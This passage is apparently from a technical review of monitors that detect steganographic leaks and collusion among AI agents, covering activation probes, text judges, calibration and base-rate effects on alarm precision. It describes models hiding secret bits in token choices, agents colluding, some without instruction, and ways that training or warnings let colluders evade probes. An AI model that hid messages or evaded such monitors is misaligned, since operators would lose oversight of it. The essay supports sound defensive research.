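Someone with a copy of the sender's model can examine its activations as well as its text. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes while the model writes. A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict some fact from these activations. If it succeeds, the activations encoded that fact in an accessible form.

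*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) used probes on models fine-tuned to leak secrets. When a prompt contained a four-letter code, the model hid it in the next 32 tokens of its answer, one bit per token. The nominal payload was 32 bits, but a random four-letter code contains only 18.8 bits of information.

They argue that statistics of the output are a poor guide here, because innocent fine-tuning also changes how a model writes. This is convincing as long as the defender has no innocently fine-tuned model for comparison. Their numerical example is weaker. They suggest that a model could hide 10 bits per token with a penalty of only 0.026 nats, but they assume that the token the sender needs is always the model's second most likely. Hiding 10 bits per token requires dividing the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, and the group the sender needs would rarely contain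 either of the model's two most likely tokens.

The first kind of probe is trained to predict the hidden bits, so the defender must know the encoding. At the final layer, it usually got 95–100% of the bits right in the leaking models, compared with about 60% in the original ones, but it failed to separate the two for one of the encodings. The second kind predicts the secret directly, so the defender doesn't need to know the encoding. It separated leaking from original models in more cases, though by a smaller margin, and one model was harder to separate when every weight had been retrained. The defender still has to train this probe on examples whose secrets they know. They can therefore use it to test whether a model is passing on a particular kind of information, such as a password or a rival's bid, but only if they have thought of that kind beforehand.

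Westphal and colleagues then scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The probe for the secret still gave a higher score than on the original model in six of eight cases, while the probe for the bits did so in three. The internal signal therefore doesn't depend on the message being readable, so an alarm from such a probe is not evidence that a receiver learned anything.

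In a follow-up with five leaking models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors that predict the secret, a linear probe and a small neural network. The alarm threshold was set for an FPR of 5%. Each detector caught four of the five models and missed a different one. An operator who used both would have caught all five, with a combined FPR of up to 10%.

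The test classifies models rather than messages, and five models are too few for a reliable true-positive rate. The 5% FPR also comes from repeated tests on the unmodified models. If a company had innocently fine-tuned a model to act on codes in its prompts, those codes might be just as easy to read from the activations, and the FPR for such models could be much higher. Westphal and colleagues also found that further training could hide the signal from both probes, but that testing the models on a narrower set of prompts brought it back.

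## Experiments on collusion monitors and the causes of their false alarms

A collusion monitor has to assess a whole group of agents, often without knowing how many of them are colluding. A probe that finds a secret in one model's activations doesn't show that two agents are working together. Two activation-based monitors have scored almost perfectly in their developers' tests, but later experiments suggest that they mostly detect agents that received instructions to collude, whether or not those agents followed them.

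### A probe on every agent

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark of simulated group tasks. Its training task has 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a choice in public and then vote. Each scenario runs twice. In one run only, two of the agents have secret instructions to push a particular option and a private channel in which to plan.

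The monitor records each agent's activations at the end of its message. A logistic regression finds the direction in activation space that best separates colluders from honest agents, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The monitor then combines the four agents' scores. One rule, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a group with exactly two colluders. Three other methods use either the spread of the scores or the activations themselves.

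The hardest test for a human reader is a blackjack game with four players, two of whom collude. One colluder, the Counter, tracks whether the remaining cards favour the players and signals this through ordinary table talk. The other, the Big Player, bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code before play. In one game, a question meant the count was bad, a brief factual statement meant it was neutral, and an enthusiastic remark meant it was good. A code with three signals carries at most 1.6 bits per hand.

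Rose and colleagues trained the monitor on committees only and applied it to 20 games with collusion and 20 without. On each of four open-weight models, the best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Choosing the best method after seeing the results overstates the monitor's performance, though this matters little for the larger Llama and Qwen models, where all five methods reached at least 0.99. On GPT-OSS-20B, the five methods' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99.

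Some collusive games scored high even though the code did not work. In four of the 20 collusive games, the Big Player's bets were uncorrelated with the count or moved against it. The AUROC of 1.00 means that these games still scored above nearly every honest one. The internal signal did not depend on any information getting through, as was also the case with the scrambled messages of Westphal and colleagues.

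The monitor may also have detected the colluders by their bets. The honest players' prompts limited them to bets of $15 to $75, while the Big Player's codes called for $0 on a bad count and, in the published examples, $150 to $250 on a good one. Players had to end their messages with the bet, and the monitor took its activations from the end of the final response. A rule that flags unusual bets would be a useful comparison for the monitor.

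### Judges that read the transcript

Rose and colleagues also asked language models to judge the table talk. The table shows how many of the 20 collusive and 20 honest games each judge flagged.

| Judge | What it received in advance | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing specific | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples of signalling | 2 | 0 |
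| Qwen3-32B | Examples from the committee task | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing specific | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples of signalling | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from the committee task | 11 | 0 |

Without preparation, neither judge could tell games with signalling from games without it. Qwen flagged almost nothing, and Claude flagged everything. After seeing examples of signalling, Claude separated the games perfectly, even though the examples used different codes from the test games. The transcripts therefore contained enough evidence, but a judge had to know what kind to look for.

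The last row is the fairest comparison with the probe, because the probe had also seen only committees. In that row, Claude caught 11 of 20 games with no false alarms, which is much worse than the probe but still useful.

On a second set of new tasks, such as sabotaged code reviews and slanted research reports, the probe did worse. With Llama-3.1-70B, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38% of collusive runs at a nominal FPR of 1%. The set had too few honest runs to measure that FPR.

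### Agents that refuse

In all these tests, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instructions. Rose and colleagues knew of this risk, so they varied the wording between scenarios and gave all four agents the same final request, leaving only the earlier system prompt different. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither half had received instructions to collude, so this check could not show whether the main probe was detecting the instructions.

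*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) added hard negatives, which are innocent cases that share surface features with collusion. Denamganaï's honest sellers, who talked openly about price floors, were hard negatives of a kind. The most important hard negatives in Mohsin and Rahman's study are refusers. They receive the same instructions and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they have decided not to take part, and they decline in the private channel. Other hard negatives coordinate privately for an honest reason, or argue openly for the option that the colluders want.

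The main experiment reused the 50 NARCBench scenarios with committees of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B. It had 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest committees, 300 of which contained refusers. Each instruction had five wordings, and the probes were tested only on episodes whose wording and scenario were both absent from their training data.

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on the new data using the NARCBench method. It separated colluders from refusers about as well as guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.46. It did little better at separating colluders from honest agents who coordinated in private, with an AUROC of 0.60.

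They then tested AcMAS, a different kind of monitor that Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built in *When Agents Go Rogue*. It averages the activations of agents known to be behaving normally and flags any agent whose activations differ too much in direction from that average. Computing the average requires no examples of misconduct, but setting the threshold does, because Xu and colleagues chose it by balancing false alarms against missed attacks. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, AcMAS reached an F1 score of 0.94 when agents took turns in fixed rounds and 0.93 when they did not.

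The code for AcMAS was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version. It flagged the following shares of agents.

| Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Instructed to collude | 88% |
| Instructed to collude, but refused | 85% |
| Coordinating privately for an honest reason | 76% |
| No special instructions | 19% |

An alarm multiplied the odds that an agent was colluding by 4.6 (88/19) when the alternative was an agent with no special instructions, but by only 1.04 when the alternative was a refuser. Xu and colleagues designed AcMAS to find agents that an attacker has compromised through prompts or messages. An operator looking for attacks might also want to know about refusers, but the alarms on honest coordinators are harder to justify.

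Even separating colluders from ordinary honest agents required little insight into the model. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size did so with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC fell to 0.54 when separating colluders from refusers.

### Instruction, goal or decision

Training on hard negatives seemed to solve the problem. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe, trained to distinguish colluders from all the honest groups, separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained a note about refusing, and the probe could have learned to detect that note.

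To check, they deleted the instructions and private messages from the model's context and had it process the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In three repeats, one on a code-review task and two with other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

This test doesn't show whether the probe detected the instructions or a goal that the model formed after reading them, because we would expect the drop in either case. With the instructions deleted, the model computes its activations from the public discussion alone, so any remaining difference has to come from what the agents wrote. A colluder who wrote a neutral message would now look honest, even if the original activations had clearly encoded a decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that no single comparison isolates the decision, and they rely on several that support the same conclusion.

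Two of the other tests hold the prompt constant. In the first, some colluders did not act on their instructions, neither making a private deal nor voting for the target option. At a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the probe flagged 59% of the committees with these colluders, compared with 90% of those where the colluders acted. In the second, all the special agents received the same invitation to collude and were told the choice was theirs. Agents who joined scored an average of 4.9 standard deviations above a normal message, and agents who refused scored 2.2. The probe's score rises with the decision to collude, but the invitation alone also raises it a good deal.

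Mohsin and Rahman interpret their results to mean that the probe mostly detects an agent holding a collusive goal that it has not refused. An intervention gives this some support. When they erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations during the discussion, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction made no such difference. But adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude.

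### Votes in the data and silence in the transcript

Mohsin and Rahman found two other faults in the usual way of testing monitors. One is scoring a discussion after the vote. If an attempt counts as collusion only when every colluder votes for the target, the votes help reveal the correct label. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 without a model, but before the vote it had no data to use. The scores of two language-model judges also fell, from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it.

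They say that NARCBench's committee task has this fault. The paper by Rose and colleagues is inconsistent on this point, with one passage describing activations from the discussion rounds and another describing activations from the final vote. Either way, Rose and colleagues kept only attempts in which both colluders voted for the target and showed signs of coordinating, which left 36 of 50. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, failed attempts were much harder to see. In more than four-fifths of the failures, no colluder argued for the target in public, compared with 19% of the successes. A benchmark that excludes failures therefore excludes many of the cases that leave no public trace.

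The remaining fault is in how researchers compare probes with text monitors. In 57% of all attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. Even a good text monitor may miss these attempts because the text contains nothing to find, while the probe has access to activations shaped by the secret instructions. If so, the probe's lead is weak evidence about the quality of the text monitor.

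To measure how much the transcript could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman had a model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% FPR it caught 5% of attempts. They call this an upper bound, but it applies only to monitors that rely on stated positions. A simple word-count classifier caught 20% of the same attempts, and Mistral-Small-24B, acting as a judge, caught 25%, so both must have picked up on tone, phrasing or some other cue. The transcript therefore held more evidence than the 5% result suggests, though still much less than the activations.

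### Recall before the vote

The monitor results below count all 1,000 attempts, and every score was taken before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman trained the free-choice probe only on agents that had the same prompt and chose for themselves, plus some extra honest agents as negative examples.

| Monitor | Recall at 1% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Published NARCBench probe | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on hard negatives | 0.86 | 0.99 |
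| Free-choice probe | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The published probe had a higher AUROC than the judge but caught less than a third as many attempts. Its detection rate of 0.07 follows almost directly from the mix of honest committees. A 1% FPR allows 19 false alarms among 1,900 honest committees. Even if all 19 came from the 300 committees with refusers, they would be only 6% of that group, so a probe that scores colluders no higher than refusers can catch only about 6% of the colluders. On a platform where agents rarely receive and refuse instructions to collude, an operator could set the threshold lower and catch more.

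The mix of honest committees also affects the FPR of the better probe, the hard-negative one. At the threshold that gave an overall FPR of 1%, it flagged about 5% of the committees with refusers and about 0.25% of all other honest committees. Committees with refusers accounted for roughly 15 of its 19 false alarms. If an attacker sent collusive instructions to many agents and most refused, the operator's FPR would move towards 5%.

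The free-choice probe is the only one trained to target the decision, and its figure of 0.45 is optimistic. When trained only on agents who joined or refused, it caught 19% of attempts. Two rounds of added negative examples raised this, but those rounds were exploratory. Its worst false alarms were on honest agents who had agreed to cooperate in private, so it may be detecting agreement more than collusion. Adding more examples of agents who joined did not help.

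### Thresholds on new tasks and new wording

The FPR of these probes changed with the material, as it did for the text detector of Bai and colleagues. Mohsin and Rahman trained the hard-negative probe on committees and used it unchanged on code review, where agents decide whether to approve a flawed change to a program. The AUROC was 0.994, but the threshold set for a 1% FPR gave 2.5%. When they trained on code review and tested on committees, the AUROC was 0.966 and the FPR was 4.0%. If recall stayed at 0.86, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would fall from 86 to 34 on code review and 22 on committees.

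The ranking still worked because it depends only on colluders scoring higher than honest agents on the same task, but the threshold failed because the honest scores had risen. Scores fell when Mohsin and Rahman warned all the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it. Recall at the old threshold dropped from 0.87 to 0.55, and false alarms almost disappeared. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. Agents trained to beat the monitor might evade it better than agents that were only told to.

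Conformal calibration is a standard way to set a threshold with a guaranteed FPR. The operator collects m honest episodes, sorts their scores from lowest to highest and places the threshold at position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

where α is the FPR the operator will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 episodes and α = 1%, k is 99, so the threshold is the highest honest score. A new honest episode raises a false alarm only if it scores higher than all 99. If it comes from the same source as the others, each of the 100 episodes is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance is at most 1%. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

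The false positive rate (FPR) is guaranteed only if the new episode is interchangeable with the calibration episodes, and unfamiliar wording breaks that condition. Honest agents with private instructions scored higher when the instructions used wording that the probe had not seen in training. A new episode with such wording was then more likely than the calibration episodes to get the highest score, so the actual FPR exceeded the guaranteed rate.

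Mohsin and Rahman fixed this by calibrating on a wording kept out of the probe's training, so that the calibration scores shifted in the same way. The actual false positive rate was then 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%. This fix relies on the next unfamiliar wording shifting the scores about as much as the calibration wording did. One person wrote all the wordings in this experiment, and instructions on a real platform would vary more.

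Moving the monitor to a new task requires new episodes from that task that the operator knows are honest, but no examples of collusion. If one in a hundred of these episodes is secretly collusive and scores high, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate will be close to the collusive episodes' scores, and the monitor will miss most colluders. A valid guarantee limits only the average false positive rate across honest episodes, so it allows a 5% rate for refusers if the rate for other honest episodes is low enough.

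### Where the probes help

An operator who can read an agent's prompt can look for collusive instructions directly. The probes are more useful when a collusive goal comes from a source the operator cannot see, as when an agent has been hijacked or learned the goal during fine-tuning.

Mohsin and Rahman tested the last case. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of colluders who had acted, with the instructions removed, and another on the replies of honest coordinators. In the test, no agent's prompt mentioned collusion. In a pilot, agents running the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time, while agents running the second copy or the original model never did.

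The hard-negative probe separated the collusive copy from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995. It still reached 0.991 on messages written before any of the colluding agents had publicly argued for the target. Two classifiers that used only public messages reached 0.76 and 0.81. Since there was no instruction to detect, this is the best evidence that the probe detects more than the text of an instruction.

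The old threshold did not work here either. It flagged every committee that included the collusive copy, but also 21% of committees with the honest copy and 28% of those with the original model. Innocent fine-tuning probably did not cause the false alarms, since they were more common with the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive committees.

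The experiment covered ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected a trace of the colluders' writing style in the weights rather than a goal. The fine-tuned agents also voted openly for an option the evidence did not support, which is cruder than the collusion a procurement platform would face.

Like the detector that used output logits, these probes are available only to whoever runs the model, so the procurement platform could not use them on suppliers' agents.

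### Collusion that nobody instructed

Both papers tested their probes on a setting by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which collusion can arise without instructions to collude. Two agents accept or reject each other's work, and the rules require each agent to base its verdict on its partner's complete log. In the version that Rose and colleagues ran, a limit on message length makes this impossible. An agent that follows the rules should therefore not accept, but some pairs accept each other's work anyway.

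Rose and colleagues collected 480 rounds and counted 229 as collusive. Without retraining, three of their five methods were no better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.73 and the next best 0.64. The true uncertainty is larger than the error ranges they report, because the 480 rounds came from only 48 runs.

The labels are also doubtful. A round counted as collusive if at least one agent colluded, although the paper's definition requires at least two agents to communicate and act together. Rose and colleagues admit that some of the agents counted as colluding may only have judged badly. If so, a perfect collusion probe would score poorly on this test.

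Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on episodes that Shi and colleagues released, where a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89. Mohsin and Rahman explain that the agents in these episodes arranged the collusion openly in the channel. Rose and colleagues found explicit reasoning about collusion in only two of their 229 rounds, but they searched the agents' justifications and later reflections rather than the messages in which the agents would have made a deal.

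The judge that Shi and colleagues used does search those messages. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which reuses the judge's prompt, shows that the judge looks for a two-sided arrangement to accept and must quote each side. If the messages contain such quotes, a text monitor can find the agreement without a probe. A text monitor cannot find pairs that reach the same result without discussing it, and neither paper shows that a probe can reliably find them.

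Rose and colleagues made one more attempt, modelled on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution for others to use. In 153 runs, at least two agents read the request, but only four agents posted a solution. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74, which cannot be distinguished from chance with only four positive cases.

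## What an alarm is worth when collusion is rare

In most experiments to date, at least a third of the test cases involved actual collusion. Operators should expect a much smaller share, so a monitor that did well in those tests could raise 200 alarms for every actual case.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Precision depends on the recall R, the false-positive rate F and the base rate π:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

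The numerator is the share of all messages that are real cases and raise an alarm. The second term in the denominator is the share that are innocent but raise one anyway. When real cases are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so far more messages can raise a false alarm than a true one.

Suppose the procurement platform carries a million messages, and 1 in 10,000 has a hidden payload. Its monitor has a recall of 49% and a false positive rate of 0.96%, the same rates the StegoGuard-LM detector has on token-choice messages at its strict threshold.

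| | Payload | No payload |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 49 | 9,599 |
| No alarm | 51 | 990,301 |

Only 49 of 9,648 alarms are real, a precision of 0.5%. An alarm still multiplies the odds of a payload by 51, but only from 1:9,999 to about 1:196.

Half the alarms would be real if false alarms fell to 49, which requires an FPR of about 0.005%. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same monitor raises 490 true alarms and about 9,590 false ones, so its precision is 4.9%. At that base rate, an FPR of 0.05% would make half the alarms real. In general, half the alarms are real when the FPR roughly equals the base rate multiplied by the recall.

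Better recall hardly improves precision. If 1 in 10,000 messages carries a payload, a monitor that caught every payload at the same FPR would have a precision of 1%, while one that kept its 49% recall and cut the FPR tenfold would reach almost 5%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of messages correctly, compared with 99% for the monitor in the table.

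### Intrusion detection had this problem first

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the site's one security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Because harmless events vastly outnumber intrusions, Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is a detector's ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise attacks.

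He assumed that the officer would put up with half of all alarms being false, and he thought this generous. Studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting the system at that rate. He had no such data for security staff, and his figure of two intrusions a day was a guess.

He then compared his requirement with published tests. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while some that looked for known attacks came close to meeting it. But he doubted the false-positive rates in the largest test. Detection fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, yet false positives did not rise, and he suspected they stayed level because the innocent traffic had not changed between training and testing. Tests of agent monitors that reuse the same tasks could understate the false-positive rate in the same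 way.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that later detectors were only slightly better. Most still flagged about 1 in 100 innocent cases, and a rare few flagged only 1 in 1,000. Erbacher applied a false-positive rate of 0.37% to a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. That gives 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about twelve an hour, so the network would need 37,000 analysts on every shift. Treating each packet as a separate case inflates the total, and Erbacher accepts that the problem would be smaller if detectors scored whole sessions.

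He also found papers that use "false alarm rate" for different quantities. Some divide the number of false alarms by the number of innocent cases, and others by the total number of alarms. For the monitor on the procurement platform, the first definition gives 0.96% and the second 99.5%.

### How many innocent cases it takes

An FPR of 0.005% is hard to achieve and hard to prove. The measured FPR of 0.96% comes from one false alarm in 104 clean replies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.024% to 5.2%. That range is so wide that the precision is also very uncertain.

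| True FPR | False alarms per million messages | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.024% | 243 | 17% |
| 0.96% | 9,599 | 0.5% |
| 5.2% | 52,000 | 0.09% |

The recall is uncertain too. With 51 detections out of 104, it could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 59%, but that only moves the precision between 0.4% and 0.6%. The base rate matters far more, because at these low levels a tenfold error in it produces nearly a tenfold error in precision, and nobody knows the base rate of collusion between agents.

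A test with no false alarms gives only an upper limit on the FPR. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which n innocent cases would all pass 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly F = 3/n

NARCBench's set of new tasks has at most a few dozen honest episodes, and no false alarms in 36 would still be consistent with an FPR of about 8%. To show that the rate is below 0.005%, an operator needs about 60,000 innocent cases with no false alarms, or about 95,000 with one. The monitor also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A monitor with a true FPR of exactly 0.005% would fail the 60,000-case test 95% of the time, and it would need a rate near 0.001% to have an even chance of passing.

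Those 60,000 cases are hard to find, because some real traffic may not be innocent. If 1 in 10,000 messages has a payload, a sample of 60,000 contains about six, and a monitor with 49% recall flags about three of them. The operator has to count those three as false alarms unless someone can show that they contain payloads. The upper limit on the false-positive rate is then about 0.013%, even if no innocent message set off the monitor. An operator can avoid this problem by generating the messages, but they may not resemble real traffic.

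The cases should also be independent. Mohsin and Rahman assembled 3,894 honest committees to measure recall at an FPR of 0.1%, which allows four false alarms. At that rate, their hard-negative probe caught 70% of attempts, down from 86% at an FPR of 1%, and their free-choice probe caught 24%, down from 45%. Even if the committees were independent, four false alarms would be compatible with a true FPR between 0.03% and 0.26%. But the committees are repeated runs of the same 50 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about a new scenario than 3,894 independent cases would be.

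Photographs are easier to collect, and specialists in hidden image data have aimed for a false-positive rate of one in a million or less. Standard detectors do badly at that level, including in tests on millions of photographs from Flickr. One remedy is to penalise false alarms more heavily than missed messages during training. In *A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect*, Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz ran this well-known detection program on more than 65,000 ordinary images, enough in principle to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.005%. The program's rate was generally high and varied with its sensitivity setting.

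Instead of counting false alarms, one can calculate their rate. Levecque, Klein and colleagues point out in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)* that measuring an FPR of one in a billion would take more than ten billion images. They worked with JPEG files saved at the highest quality, where the rounding errors left by decompression follow nearly the same distribution in every image with no hidden message, whatever the camera. Their detector flags an image whose errors don't fit that distribution. Because the distribution is known, they can calculate the threshold for any FPR they choose.

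The calculated limit on false positives held for artificial images made of random pixels, but the false-positive rate exceeded it on 70,000 real photographs. The rate fell below the limit once Levecque and colleagues ignored the smooth parts of each image and replaced the formula with a sample of errors from about 100 real images. These changes left 3% of images unclassifiable, and at low false-positive rates the detector caught far fewer hidden messages than an existing method did. A text monitor would need a property of innocent messages that is equally stable across agents and tasks. Such a property may be hard to find, because the thresholds of text detectors and collusion probes have shifted so much between tasks.

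### AUROC and precision-recall curves

AUROC compares one message that carries a payload with one innocent message at a time, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. The token-choice detector has an AUROC of 0.99 whether payloads are in half the messages or in 1 in 10,000. An AUROC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of innocent messages score higher than a message with a payload. That is about one text in a test with 104 innocent texts, but about 10,000 messages on the procurement platform.

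A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, which makes false alarms more visible. Its baseline is the precision of random guessing, which equals the share of real cases in the test set. Dimgba and Williams report an area under this curve of 0.97 for their detector on all three channels together. That is less impressive than it sounds, because three-quarters of their texts had a hidden message and guessing would have scored 0.75. On synonym texts alone, the area was 0.70 against a baseline of 0.50.

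Precision depends on the mix of cases it was measured on, but Bayes' rule can convert it from one mix to another. The table shows the converted precision for the token-choice detector at both thresholds.

| Share of messages with a payload | Precision of guessing | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 98% | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 34% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
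| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The conversion is only as accurate as the measured FPR. If an experimenter sets the threshold above the highest of 104 innocent scores, the curve shows a precision of 100%. The true FPR at that threshold could still be 2.8%, in which case fewer than 1 in 500 alarms on the platform would be real.

The mix of cases can also affect how a detector learns. *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2016) describes a method that needs no labelled training images. It hides a message in a copy of every image in an unsorted collection, then hides a second message to make a twice-altered copy. A classifier learns to tell the originals from the twice-altered copies and is then applied to the once-altered ones. If it classes a once-altered copy as twice-altered, the original image probably already had a hidden message,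 and if it classes the copy as an original, the image probably had none.

If almost all the original images are innocent, almost every once-altered copy has one message. The classifier learned to separate images with zero messages from images with two, so these copies fall in between, and Lerch-Hostalot and Megías acknowledge that they can be misclassified. When real cases are rare, the misclassified innocent images could easily outnumber them.

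### Messages, auctions and pairs

All these figures depend on what counts as a case. Axelsson grouped his log records in tens and admitted that this avoided the harder question of how much data a detector should see before anyone can say it has missed an attack.

On the procurement platform, a million messages make up 20,000 auctions of fifty messages each. Suppose all 100 hidden messages come from two rigged auctions in which every message has a payload. The base rate per auction is again 1 in 10,000, but the precision now depends on how the operator combines each auction's fifty results.

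| Rule for flagging an auction | Honest auctions flagged | Rigged auctions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm or more | 7,650 | 2 |
| Eight alarms or more, if false alarms are independent | 0 | 2 |
| Eight alarms or more, if the same few auctions cause all the false alarms | 192 | 2 |

Under the first rule, each honest auction has fifty chances to raise a false alarm, and 38% of honest auctions raise at least one. Under the second rule, an honest auction would need eight separate false alarms to be flagged, while a rigged one averages more than 24 alarms. The third row has the same FPR per message, but 0.96% of honest auctions involve agents whose writing always sets off the monitor. Precision is then about 1%, however many messages the operator combines. An operator can tell which row is closer to the truth by checking whether false alarms cluster on particular agents.

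Research on detecting data hidden in images has taken a similar approach. Pevný and Ker, in *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, look for a guilty user among many by scoring everything each user has sent. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* proposes first flagging suspicious channels at a low false-positive rate, then searching only those channels with a detector that misses very little.

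Combining messages helps a detector less when a sender hides data in only a few of them. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* found that in many situations a sender should not spread the payload across every available cover. If a ring hides a payload in one message of a fifty-message auction, the other 49 add only noise to the total.

Collusion also takes at least two agents, so an operator may want to test pairs. Twenty suppliers form 190 pairs. If each test has an FPR of 1%, an honest auction produces 1.9 false alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, 85% of honest auctions would produce at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 1% in an honest auction, each pair needs an FPR of 0.0053%, which takes about 57,000 honest pairs to confirm. The correction is valid even when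 the tests overlap. Levecque and colleagues use it to combine 64 tests on each image.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Dimgba and Williams used when comparing attackers' strategies, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. That is closer to what an operator wants, but if only one pair in 190 is colluding, that pair has to meet roughly the same standard as under Bonferroni.

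Mohsin and Rahman avoided dividing the threshold. One of their monitors searched every possible group of suspects in a committee and kept the highest score. They set its threshold using the highest score from each honest committee, which already reflects the number of groups searched. To account for repeated checks over time, they likewise limited the share of honest discussions that would ever raise an alarm. A simpler monitor, which used the highest score of any single agent in the latest round, had an actual FPR of 0.8% at a target of 1% and caught 93% of attempts. It usually raised the alarm in the round when the collusive instructions arrived, so it was probably detecting the instructions.

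### A second check

An operator can also run a different test on every flagged message. Suppose the second test catches 90% of real cases and has an FPR of 1%. It would keep 44 of the 49 true alarms and 96 of the 9,599 false ones, raising precision from 0.5% to 31%.

The gain depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If half of the false alarms come from odd phrasing that also triggers the second test, about 4,850 false alarms remain and the precision is only 0.9%. A second language model reading the same text is therefore a poor choice for the second test. Denamganaï's test, which rewords a message and checks whether the partner's behaviour changes, relies on different evidence. So does a comparison of one supplier's bids with information that only another supplier had.

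Investigators can also use other evidence to decide where to run a detector. *Cover-aware Steganalysis* describes an investigator who searches thousands of images on a suspect's computer with a detector that has a true-positive rate of 95% and an FPR of 5%. If a tenth of the images had hidden messages, 68% of the alarms would be real. On traffic where only 1 in 10,000 images had a hidden message, 0.2% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

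### The cost of following up

An alarm can be useful without proving collusion. At a precision of 0.5%, a reviewer checks 197 alarms for each real case, compared with 10,000 messages when reading at random. If a review costs c and always reaches the right answer, finding each real case costs c divided by the precision. The table assumes Erbacher's rate of twelve alerts an hour.

| What the reviewer reads | Base rate | Reviews per real case | Hours per real case |
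|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 833 |
| Alarms at the lenient threshold | 1 in 10,000 | 3,366 | 280 |
| Alarms at the strict threshold | 1 in 10,000 | 197 | 16 |
| Alarms at the strict threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 21 | 1.7 |
| Alarms from a monitor with an FPR of 0.005% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.2 |

At $60 an hour, finding a real case with the strict threshold costs about $1,000, which is cheap if it exposes a rigged contract worth far more. Because the false positive rate is uncertain, the 197 reviews could be as few as 6 or as many as 1,070.

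Averages can make a looser threshold look better than it is. The lenient threshold finds all 100 payloads instead of 49, but finding the extra 51 takes about 327,000 more reviews, or 534 hours of review per extra payload. An operator should loosen the threshold only while finding the next payload is worth more than the reviews it requires.

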